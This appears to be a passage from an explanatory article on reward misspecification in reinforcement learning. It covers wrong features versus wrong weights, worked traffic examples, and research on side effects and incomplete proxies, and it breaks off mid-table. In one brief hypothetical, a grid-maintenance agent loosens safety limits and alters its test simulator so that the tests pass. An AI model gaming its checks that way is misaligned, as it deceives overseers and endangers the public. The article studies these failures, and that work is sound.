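# Ontological and numeric reward misspecification in reinforcement learning

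## Proxy rewards and the two ways they go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. Its designers write a reward function, a formula that gives what happens a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make the total score as high as possible. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between this formula and what the designers want. It is ontological if the formula measures the wrong quantity or leaves out something that matters, and numeric if the formula has the right quantities but weights them in the wrong proportions.

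### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. For each state, a policy may specify a single action or give a probability for each possible action.

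Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return as the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains slightly by earning the reward sooner. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are separate runs with a start and an end, such as one game or ten minutes of simulated traffic. If the length of an episode is fixed, the designer can set the factor to 1 and add up the rewards without discounting. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment.

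The designer writes a formula that scores single moments, but training selects policies by their total reward. A policy can therefore accept a low reward now for higher ones later, or build up a large total by collecting a small reward over and over. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball. The bonus looks sensible for a single touch, but because the agent can collect it repeatedly, it might learn to keep touching the ball and letting go without trying to win.

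### Rewards as weighted sums

Few tasks have a single goal. The people who run a road want short journeys, smooth driving and safe gaps between cars, and these pull against one another. A common way to get one number out of several goals is to measure each with a quantity, multiply each quantity by a constant, and add:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature, meaning a measured quantity, and each w is the weight that sets how much that feature matters relative to the others. The weight is negative if the designer wants less of the feature. For traffic control, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists total commute time, vehicle speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles as possible features. Because the formula is a plain sum, the reward for a whole run equals the same weights times the run's feature totals. *Asking Smarter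 Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from people, gives this equation. With two features, two totals are therefore enough to score a policy.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A reward with n weights therefore involves n − 1 real choices. With two features, the only choice is the exchange rate between them, such as how many seconds of commuting one harsh braking is worth. This rate depends on the units, so it is easy to get wrong. If a designer switches the commute from seconds to minutes without changing the weights, braking counts sixty times as much as before relative to commute time.

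The linear form leaves the designer considerable freedom because a feature can be anything a computer can calculate, including the square of an acceleration. Shi and Knox adopt it partly for that reason. But when a neural network computes the reward directly, there may be no list of feature weights to inspect, and it becomes harder to tell a wrong feature from a wrong weight.

### True rewards, proxy rewards and the 2022 taxonomy

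The true reward is the score that would express what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. In chess the two can coincide. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position, which covers everything that matters to a player who only wants to win. In most tasks, the true reward is harder to specify. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats it as too complex to write out exactly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) add that designers choose what they can measure or what an algorithm can easily optimise. They give the example of a recommender system whose engineers may care about users' sense of well-being but use clicks and minutes watched because well-being is difficult to measure. Engineers can also fit a proxy to human feedback instead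 of writing it by hand, though *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that such feedback may be noisy or inconsistent.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference. Order is the right criterion because a proxy that multiplies every true score by a hundred has the wrong numbers nearly everywhere but does no harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* uses a cruder test, which that harmless proxy could fail. It defines reward hacking as occurring whenever the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some action in some state. It is more useful to define reward hacking as behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Under this definition, a misspecified reward formula need not lead to reward hacking, which is a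 fault in the behaviour.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks and sorted them into three types, which they explain with examples from traffic. Four proxies are numeric, four are ontological, and one has an error of scope.

Numeric misspecification, which "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" calls misweighting, occurs when the proxy and the true reward "capture the same desiderata, but differ on their relative importance". Suppose the true reward penalizes both commute time and acceleration, the latter to limit carbon emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too little weight penalizes emissions too little.

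Ontological misspecification occurs when the proxy and true rewards "use different desiderata to capture the same concept". A traffic engineer can express congestion as a high average commute time or a low average speed. If the designers care about commute time but the proxy measures speed, the proxy is ontologically misspecified.

Scope misspecification occurs when the proxy measures the right quantity over too small a region or period. A city might monitor speed only on its highways because monitoring every road costs too much, and a policy that scores well on the highways may push congestion onto local streets.

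The word "ontological" invites a misreading. It suggests a proxy that aims at something foreign to the task, and in this taxonomy it usually means a plausible measure of the right concern. Shi and Knox show how such measures arise in ordinary, careful work. Their procedure starts from objectives, finds measurable stand-ins for them, and fits the weights afterwards. For a driving task they turn "minimize collisions" into peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. That is a reasonable choice, since a crash involves a violent change of speed. An emergency stop that prevents a crash involves one too. An ontological error enters at the step where the designer picks the stand-in, and a numeric error at the later step where the designer fits the weights. (Pan and colleagues also count as ontological some proxies that leave a concern out altogether, though one could write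 an omission as a weight of zero.)

### An ontological error, with invented numbers

Suppose ten cars each have 1 km to cover. Nine are on a highway, and one, controlled by a trained policy, is on a ramp. The designers want a low average commute time but use average speed as the proxy reward. An episode lasts 600 seconds, and a car that doesn't arrive by the end counts as a 600-second commute. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

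| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stays stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the nine highway cars | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Mean speed (proxy) | 20 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Mean commute (what the designers want low) | 50 s | 90 s |

If the ramp car merges, the others slow down to make room and everyone drives at 20 m/s, which takes 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 m/s and arrive in 33.3 seconds. The mean speed is then (9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27 m/s, and the mean commute is (9 × 33.3 + 600) / 10 = 90 seconds. Keeping the car on the ramp therefore raises the proxy, mean speed, by more than a third, but makes the mean commute 80 per cent longer. An agent that maximises mean speed will leave the car there, and Pan and colleagues saw larger trained policies do this in a simulated merge.

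Mean speed is a reasonable proxy for mean commute time when all the cars drive at the same speed, because raising that speed always shortens the commute, for example from 50 seconds at 20 m/s to 40 seconds at 25 m/s. The two measures can disagree when the cars' speeds differ. Stopping the ramp car lowers the mean speed by 2 m/s, but the other nine cars then drive faster and raise it by 9 m/s, a net gain of 7 m/s. Those nine cars save 150 seconds between them, while the ramp car loses 550, so total commute time rises by 400 seconds.

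Whether the error shows also depends on the number of highway cars. With speeds still at 20 and 30 m/s and one highway car, merging gives both a higher mean speed and a shorter mean commute than blocking the ramp. With three or more highway cars, blocking gives the higher mean speed, but it does not give the shorter mean commute until there are 34 (and then only because the episode cuts off the ramp car's wait at 600 seconds). A designer who tested the proxy on a nearly empty road would find that it ranked the two policies correctly.

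### A numeric error, with invented numbers

Now suppose the designers care about both commute time and harsh braking, and the proxy includes both. This example uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The figures are again invented. Policy A has a commute of 60 seconds and 10 harsh brakings. Policy B drives more aggressively, with a commute of 50 seconds and 30 harsh brakings. The weight on commute time is 1 throughout, and the true weight on braking is also 1.

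With the true weight, A costs 60 + 10 = 70 and B costs 50 + 30 = 80, so A is better. If the designer writes 0.2 instead, A costs 60 + 2 = 62 and B costs 50 + 6 = 56, and B is better. To find where the order changes, call the braking weight w and set the two costs equal:

60 + 10w = 50 + 30w

This gives 10 = 20w, so w = 0.5. B saves 10 seconds but adds 20 harsh brakings, so it is better only if each braking counts for less than half a second.

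| Weight on braking | Cost of A | Cost of B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true weight) | 70 | 80 | A |
| 0.6 | 66 | 68 | A |
| 0.5 | 65 | 65 | tie |
| 0.4 | 64 | 62 | B |
| 0.2 | 62 | 56 | B |

The harm from a wrong weight depends on which side of the switching point the weight falls, and hardly at all on how far it is from the correct value. If the designer sets the weight to 0.51 when the correct value is 1, the best policy under the proxy is still A, so the error does no harm. At 0.49 the best policy is B, which brakes harshly 30 times, and the true cost rises from 70 to 80. Lowering the weight further, even to zero, does no more harm because the best policy is still B and its true cost is still 80.

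More policies mean more switching points. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes this kind of error as a misplaced tradeoff point, the ratio of two features' weights, and illustrates it with an assistant that books a flight for Alice. The four flights cost 1, 2, 6 and 9 dollars and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a weight on time nine times the weight on cost, but her past choices suggest the reverse. The same calculation as above gives three switching points. The nine-hour flight is best if an hour is worth less than 25 cents to her, the five-hour flight from there up to about 1.33 dollars, the two-hour flight up to 3 dollars, and the one-hour flight above that. An assistant that took an hour to be worth 9 dollars when the right figure was 4 would still book the right flight,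 because both values are above 3 dollars.

This pattern is standard in decision problems with several objectives. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, the weighted score of any one policy is a linear function of the weights, so each policy traces a straight line (or a flat surface, with more features) as the weights change. The best attainable score is the highest of these lines at each weight, so it bends where the top line changes but does not jump. In the braking example, the lowest attainable proxy cost passes through 65 at w = 0.5 without a jump, while the behaviour that achieves it changes completely.

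Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a version of this for reinforcement learning in general. A small change in the reward always produces a limited change in the best attainable return, but it can change the best policy abruptly. The best policy varies continuously where every state has a single best action and this stays true for nearby rewards. Where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy between them. Xu's result also shows where the two-policy example is too stark. Real drivers can brake by degrees, and if the available policies form a smooth range, reducing the weight on braking can make the driving gradually harsher with no single switching point. The all-or-nothing pattern arises when the good policies are separate, as merging and not merging are.

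The size of the smallest harmful error depends on how close the true weights are to a switching point, and they can be very close. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone with reward −1, and from the stepping stone a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state for a long wait. The best policy always moves on, while the worst stays on the stepping stone and collects −1 at every step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20, a small credit for being on the way to the goal. If the wait is long enough, visits to the goal are so rare that staying on the stepping stone earns more proxy reward per step, so the best policy under the proxy is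 the worst under the true reward.

This is a numeric error if the features are the shares of time the agent spends in each state. (A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state and takes each action there.) One of the three weights is wrong, by an amount that is small relative to M. The theorem covers only this environment, which Marklund and colleagues designed to be this sensitive, so it doesn't estimate how often real tasks behave this way. It does show that a nearly correct reward does not always yield a nearly correct policy.

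### What the designer sees

Both tables above show the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. In an experiment, researchers write down a proxy reward and a true reward, train the agent on the proxy, and compute the true reward to see what happened. Outside experiments, the true reward is something nobody has managed to write down or that is impractical to measure. Pan and colleagues remark that in applications such as traffic control or epidemic response it may be observed "only sporadically or not at all".

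Both errors are hard to detect because nobody measures the true reward while the agent trains, so the designer sees only the proxy improve. In the ramp example, training raises the mean speed from 20 to 27 m/s, which looks like success. In the braking example, with a weight of 0.2, training moves the agent from policy A to policy B. The proxy cost falls from 62 to 56, which also looks like progress, while the true cost rises unrecorded from 70 to 80. Early checks may not help either. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a high proxy reward does go with real quality early in training, so a designer who inspects the agent then may find good behaviour and trust the formula as a result.

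## Rewards that leave something out: work from 2016 to 2020

Early research on misspecified rewards focused more on concerns the designer never thought of than on concerns the designer measured or weighted poorly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unexpected harm from a system designed for an ordinary task. The first, negative side effects, comes from leaving a variable out of the reward.

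"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward. The paper notes that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent that maximises such an objective will do a lot of damage for a tiny gain. The robot would break ten vases if that let it finish one second sooner.

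The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues expect the unlisted changes to be bad on average, because the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want. This reasoning is plausible for an office, but less so for a building after an earthquake.

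"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses a general penalty for changing the environment as one remedy for negative side effects. The simplest version measures the distance between the current state and the starting state, but a robot with that penalty would also resist changes that other people make. A better version compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the room is described, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. A designer who wants to penalise change in general must still decide which changes count, which is close to the original problem of choosing features.

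Amodei and colleagues discuss rewards that measure the wrong thing under a separate heading, reward hacking. In their example, an office cleaning robot normally uses more bleach the more it cleans. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. The 2022 taxonomy would call both the reward that omits the vase and the reward for bleach use ontological errors. None of the five problems is about wrong weights.

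### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another 2016 suggestion was to make the agent uncertain about its reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a method. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on the dirt paths and lawns she expects. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. If it optimizes her reward as written, it drives straight through the lava.

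The method starts from an assumption about Alice: she is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. The agent therefore works out how it would behave in that training environment if it maximised her proxy, and records the average feature totals, φ̃. It then considers every candidate set of true weights w and updates its belief in each:

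P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's belief in w before it sees the proxy, and w·φ̃ is the score of the resulting behaviour if w is the true reward. β measures how good a reward designer Alice is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, so a candidate w gains support only if her proxy leads to behaviour that scores well under w compared with the behaviour the other proxies would produce.

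The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever proxy Alice writes. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so it affects neither. If the agent's initial belief about the lava weight is independent of its other beliefs, it ends up exactly as uncertain about that weight as it began. Alice's formula gives lava a weight of zero, but the agent doesn't treat that zero as information about what she wants.

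The same reasoning applies to a weight that Alice did consider. In the earlier braking example, policy A is best whether she writes a weight of 1 or 0.6, so from either figure the agent can infer only that the true weight is probably above the switching point of 0.5.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling proxies or by treating the proxy's behaviour in the training environment as a set of expert demonstrations.

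The agent also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Maximising expected reward ignores that uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the average weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every step subtracts 1 from the score. The route across the lava takes 6 steps, two of them on lava, and the detour takes 10. The agent samples three possible lava weights from its distribution over weights: −8, 0 and 8. Their average is 0, so the expected scores are −6 for the lava route and −10 for the detour, and the agent crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent score each route using the worst weights in the sample. The lava route then scores −6 − 16 = −22 and the detour still scores −10, so the agent takes the detour.

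They tested the method on small grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. When the agent had an indicator feature for each type of terrain, including lava, it reliably avoided the lava. This is the easy case, because someone has already given the agent a feature for the terrain Alice forgot.

In a harder test, the agent had no lava indicator and instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The researchers fitted the proxy to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The agent still avoided lava. Its readings there were unlike those in training, so weights that gave similar rewards for dirt and grass could give very different rewards for lava. In another version, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned a reward to each label.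 All the methods did worse, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target.

So the agent doesn't need a feature called "lava", but it does need inputs that distinguish lava and a candidate reward that scores lava about right. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes little about the set of candidate rewards beyond a prior over them and a feasible way to update it. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a reward outside the set above zero.

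Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method would probably fail if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell. With pure colours it's easy to see why. Their maps show lava in red, grass in green and the target in yellow, and yellow is red plus green. A weighted sum of the colour values therefore scores the target as the lava score plus the grass score, and no choice of weights can make the target good while lava and grass are both bad. A forgotten concern becomes an uncertain weight only if the features can express it. (Later methods let a robot notice from a person's corrections that a feature is missing.)

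Caution can also make the robot avoid something valuable. The robot in the example would make the same detour round a field of gold, because the worst sampled weight for gold would be just as bad. The method also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, which isn't true of a designer who always underrates the same concern.

### Attributes that compete for resources

In the lava example, the omission does no harm until the environment changes. But an omission can also do harm in an unchanged environment if the agent optimises hard enough. Economists had long studied a similar problem in contracts, which cannot provide for every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared these contracts to reward functions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; presented at NeurIPS 2020) then built a mathematical model of the problem.

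In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy reward includes only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow, or the proxy rises without limit if nothing stops it.

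Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. They prove it by contradiction. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. This would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. The table shows an example with invented starting values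 and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the incomplete proxy also increases the true reward. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget (49 − 36), enough to raise revenue from 1 to 3.7. Near the end, lowering diversity from 1 to 0 frees only one unit, which raises revenue from 7 to 7.07. The agent still makes this trade because it increases the proxy. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by about 0.14 and the true reward falls by almost 1.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and the true reward eventually fell below its starting value each time.

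### When the result fails

A state with one attribute at its minimum can still be optimal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose the true reward is 10 times revenue, plus diversity, and the two can total at most 10. The best state then has all the resources in revenue, and optimizing a proxy that leaves out diversity leads to the same state.

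Their second theorem gives the conditions under which harm is certain. For any level of true reward, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will bring the true reward down to that level or below if two conditions hold. The first is that the minimum possible value of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. The second concerns how the attributes trade off, and requires that, for every level of true reward, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

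A one-for-one trade-off violates this condition. Suppose the true reward is revenue plus diversity, the two can total at most 10, and diversity has no lower limit. The agent can push revenue to a million and diversity to nearly minus a million, and the true reward is still 10. Diminishing returns restore the condition. Suppose instead that the true reward is −e^(−a) − e^(−b) and a + b can be at most 0. When a and b are both 0, the reward is −2. Raising a to 5 forces b down to −5, and the reward falls to about −148. At 10 and −10, it is about −22,000.

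In the recommender table, the loss stops at 14.1 because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Many real quantities also have a minimum, and reaching it need not be disastrous. The model also requires every attribute to compete with every other. If well-being rose along with engagement, a designer could leave it out of the reward without harm. The attributes in the reward must also be things the person values, measured correctly, so the model does not cover a proxy such as mean speed in place of commute time. It does cover a simple omission, such as the reward for epidemic policy with no term for political cost that Pan and colleagues later tested.

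### Remedies in the 2020 model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. Their proof applies to a proxy that equals the true reward with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values. The gain may be small, however. In the first row of the table, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so an agent that may not change them can't improve on 16. The agent also has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which is the difficulty Amodei and colleagues had with penalising change.

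The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between checks the agent might wreck an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that lowers an omitted attribute only when the proxy benefits from the freed resources. The person should then include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as the gain in true reward per unit of resource. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' initial proxy was the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1, and the person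 should switch the agent off. The agent must also change the world slowly enough between checks for the person to react.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if returns diminish and costs rise smoothly. In each round, the proxy includes the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest fixed. From the first row of the table, one round can trade revenue against diversity until both are 5, and the next can do the same for engagement and well-being. The true reward reaches 20 after two rounds.

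This is hard for the person, who must know the state of every attribute and how much each matters at the moment. The designers left out well-being because they could hardly measure it, but they would have to measure it to know when to stop.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also argues that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance, though it grants that a designer can patch a reward against any failure once someone has found it. In its hypothetical example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

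The paper also puts a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. Its agent knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. The safety threshold lies between two levels of performance. The upper one is what a policy can achieve without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower one comes from expertly maximising a reward unrelated to the true one. To stay above the threshold, the designer must supply at least

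(1/p) × D

bits. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over environments, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. D measures how far the threshold is above the lower level, and it grows as that level approaches zero. Roughly, D is the cost of pointing out one safe outcome. Since that outcome may turn out to be unattainable, the designer needs about 1/p alternatives.

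The size of the bound depends heavily on D. With a threshold of 0.5, a lower level of 0.01 and p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. D counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, so it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. The paper gets its figure of millions or billions of terabytes by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify a single outcome.

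The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about the others. This assumption fails when the true reward is a weighted sum of four known features, because the four weights determine the reward of every outcome. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward. The paper argues that the bound would still be very large, but its argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable.

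The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, optimising some proxy to a limited extent beats the uninformed policy. The recommender table has the same pattern, with the true reward highest when the proxy reaches 10 out of a possible 14.1. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this stopping point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation set on principle. The table supports the premise, since nothing in the proxy column marks 10 as special. Maier, Maier and David also think severe failure is the likely default, but that is a judgement about real systems and doesn't follow from a model like this one.

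### Harm with nothing left out

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives test scores for education and step counts for health as everyday examples of proxies. Neth objects that the 2020 model considers only proxies that omit some attributes, when a proxy can also depend on every attribute but simplify how they combine. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off wrongly. These proxies are numerically misspecified, and their formulas can be more complicated than a weighted sum.

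Their theorem is about the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For any state on the frontier, however little people value it, some proxy increases with every attribute and has its maximum there. In the recommender example, the worst state on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, for a true reward of 10. A weighted sum can get close to that state. With a weight of 100 on revenue and 1 on each of the others, revenue ends just below 10 and the others at 0.1. The true reward is then 10.3, lower than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out two attributes altogether.

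A hundredfold error is large, and doubling the weight on revenue lowers the true reward only from 20 to 18.9, because the possible states in this example form a smooth curve. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, a much smaller error made the worst policy look best. A proxy that includes every attribute also keeps the agent on the frontier, so the agent in the recommender example can't reduce all four attributes to zero. Cross and colleagues show that harmful proxies of this kind exist, but their model does not give the probability that a designer or a training process would produce one.

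## Wrong weights: the 2021 audit of driving rewards

A designer who has listed every feature that matters still has to decide how much weight to give each one. For a self-driving car, that includes deciding how many minutes of travel time one collision is worth, and few people could readily give a number.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe this problem within a single feature, obeying the law. Penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes jail time, with no obvious way to convert one into another. One solution they suggest is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure agencies use to price small changes in the risk of death. If passengers value an hour at $20 (an invented figure), one expected death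 should weigh as much as 580,000 hours of travel.

A weighted sum may be the wrong formula even if its weights are well chosen. If each kilometre of progress earns the same reward, a taxi that stops halfway through every trip scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though Knox and colleagues prefer the second.

Designers of traffic-light controllers have similar trouble choosing weights. They want short travel times, but travel time also depends on things the lights don't control, so they usually reward a weighted sum of other measures, such as queue length, waiting time and delay. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, varied the weights on waiting time and queue length. Both measures correlate with travel time, yet different weights led to very different travel times. *A Survey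 on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) also warns that minor differences in the weights can change the results dramatically, and says that no principled way to choose them is known.

Zheng and colleagues avoid the choice by using queue length alone. Adding up the queue second by second gives the total time that cars spend waiting. For example, three cars queuing for ten seconds make 30 car-seconds. If every car is either waiting or moving at full speed, as the proof assumes, average travel time is this total divided by the number of cars, plus the time the trip would take on an empty road. A shorter average queue therefore means a shorter average trip.

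In simulated uniform traffic, a controller trained on queue length alone achieved an average travel time of 31.66 seconds. Training on delay alone gave 105.57 seconds, and training on both gave 40.02 seconds, even though the researchers had tuned their ratio. The comparison is mostly about features, but it also shows that tuning the weights didn't undo the harm from adding a plausible second measure.

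### What a wrong weight can do

An agent that perfectly optimises a weighted sum of features will choose a Pareto optimal policy even if the weights are wrong, as long as every weight is positive and every feature is written so that more is better. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one.

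The proof is short. Let Fᵢ(π) be the expected total of feature i under policy π, and let π* be the policy with the highest weighted sum. Suppose another policy π′ dominated π*. Its score would exceed that of π* by

Σ wᵢ [Fᵢ(π′) − Fᵢ(π*)]

No term in this sum is negative, and at least one is positive, so π′ would score higher than π*. That contradicts the assumption that π* scores highest.

In the earlier braking example, a wrong weight led the agent to policy B (50 seconds, 30 harsh brakings) instead of policy A (60 seconds, 10 harsh brakings), but B at least takes less time. A third policy, C, also invented, takes a longer, faster road and covers 2 km in 70 seconds with 35 harsh brakings. C is worse than A and B on both time and braking, so no positive weights can make it the best. But its mean speed is 28.6 m/s, while A and B, which cover 1 km, average 16.7 and 20 m/s, so a designer who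 replaced both features with mean speed would get C.

A purely numeric error therefore leads the agent to make a real trade-off that the designers didn't want, while an ontological error can lead it to a policy that another policy beats on every true objective. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, find the same danger when an agent learns the wrong objectives from human comparisons.

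The guarantee holds only if the agent optimises the reward exactly, and a half-trained agent may be wasteful on every feature. The weights must also be positive. If the weight on braking is zero, two policies with the same commute earn the same reward however often they brake, and the agent may settle on the worse one. If the weight has the wrong sign, the agent will brake harshly on purpose. The guarantee doesn't cover omitted features either, because leaving a feature out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

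Some good trade-offs are also not optimal under any weights. Suppose a policy D takes 56 seconds with 25 harsh brakings. Neither A nor B dominates it, and it would suit a designer who wanted at most 57 seconds and 25 brakings. But D beats A only if the weight on braking is below 0.27, and beats B only if the weight is above 1.2, so no weight makes it the best of the three. Qiu and colleagues prove that this can happen when each policy must pick a single action in each state.

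An agent that is allowed to randomise can do better than D by following A on half its trips and B on the other half, which averages 55 seconds and 20 brakings. But the designer has little control over the mixture through the weights, because every mixture of A and B ties at a weight of exactly 0.5, and at any other weight the best policy is A alone or B alone.

Pareto optimality also rules out very few policies. A car that never leaves its parking space can be Pareto optimal, because no policy has fewer collisions, and so can a reckless car if no policy is faster. Whether a reward leads to acceptable driving depends on how it weighs collisions against speed, and Knox and colleagues checked this tradeoff in published reward functions.

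### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The audit covered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one the researchers had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue when the survey began. The researchers picked 10 arbitrarily for close study and asked those papers' authors for missing details. Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. The calculations that follow could be done for nine of the 10 rewards, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task.

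The test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that any appropriate group of people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score.

| Task | Penalty for the collision itself | Score for crashing halfway | Score for staying parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA simulator's own reward | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 |
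| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 |
| Town driving, partly by imitation | 100 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 |
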